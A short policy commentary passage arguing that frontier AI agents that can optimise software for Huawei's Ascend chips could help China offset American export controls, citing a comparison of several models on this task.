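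Automation weakens the case for selling American AI as widely as possible, because customers can use frontier agents to do AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes tests of how well AI models improve software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, followed by GPT-5.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Better software gets more computing power from the same chips, so American models could help China ease the shortage that American export controls create. This work would be hard to block because a request to speed up a program for an Ascend chip looks much like ordinary programming. A Chinese company that lost access to American models could also switch to GLM-5.3.
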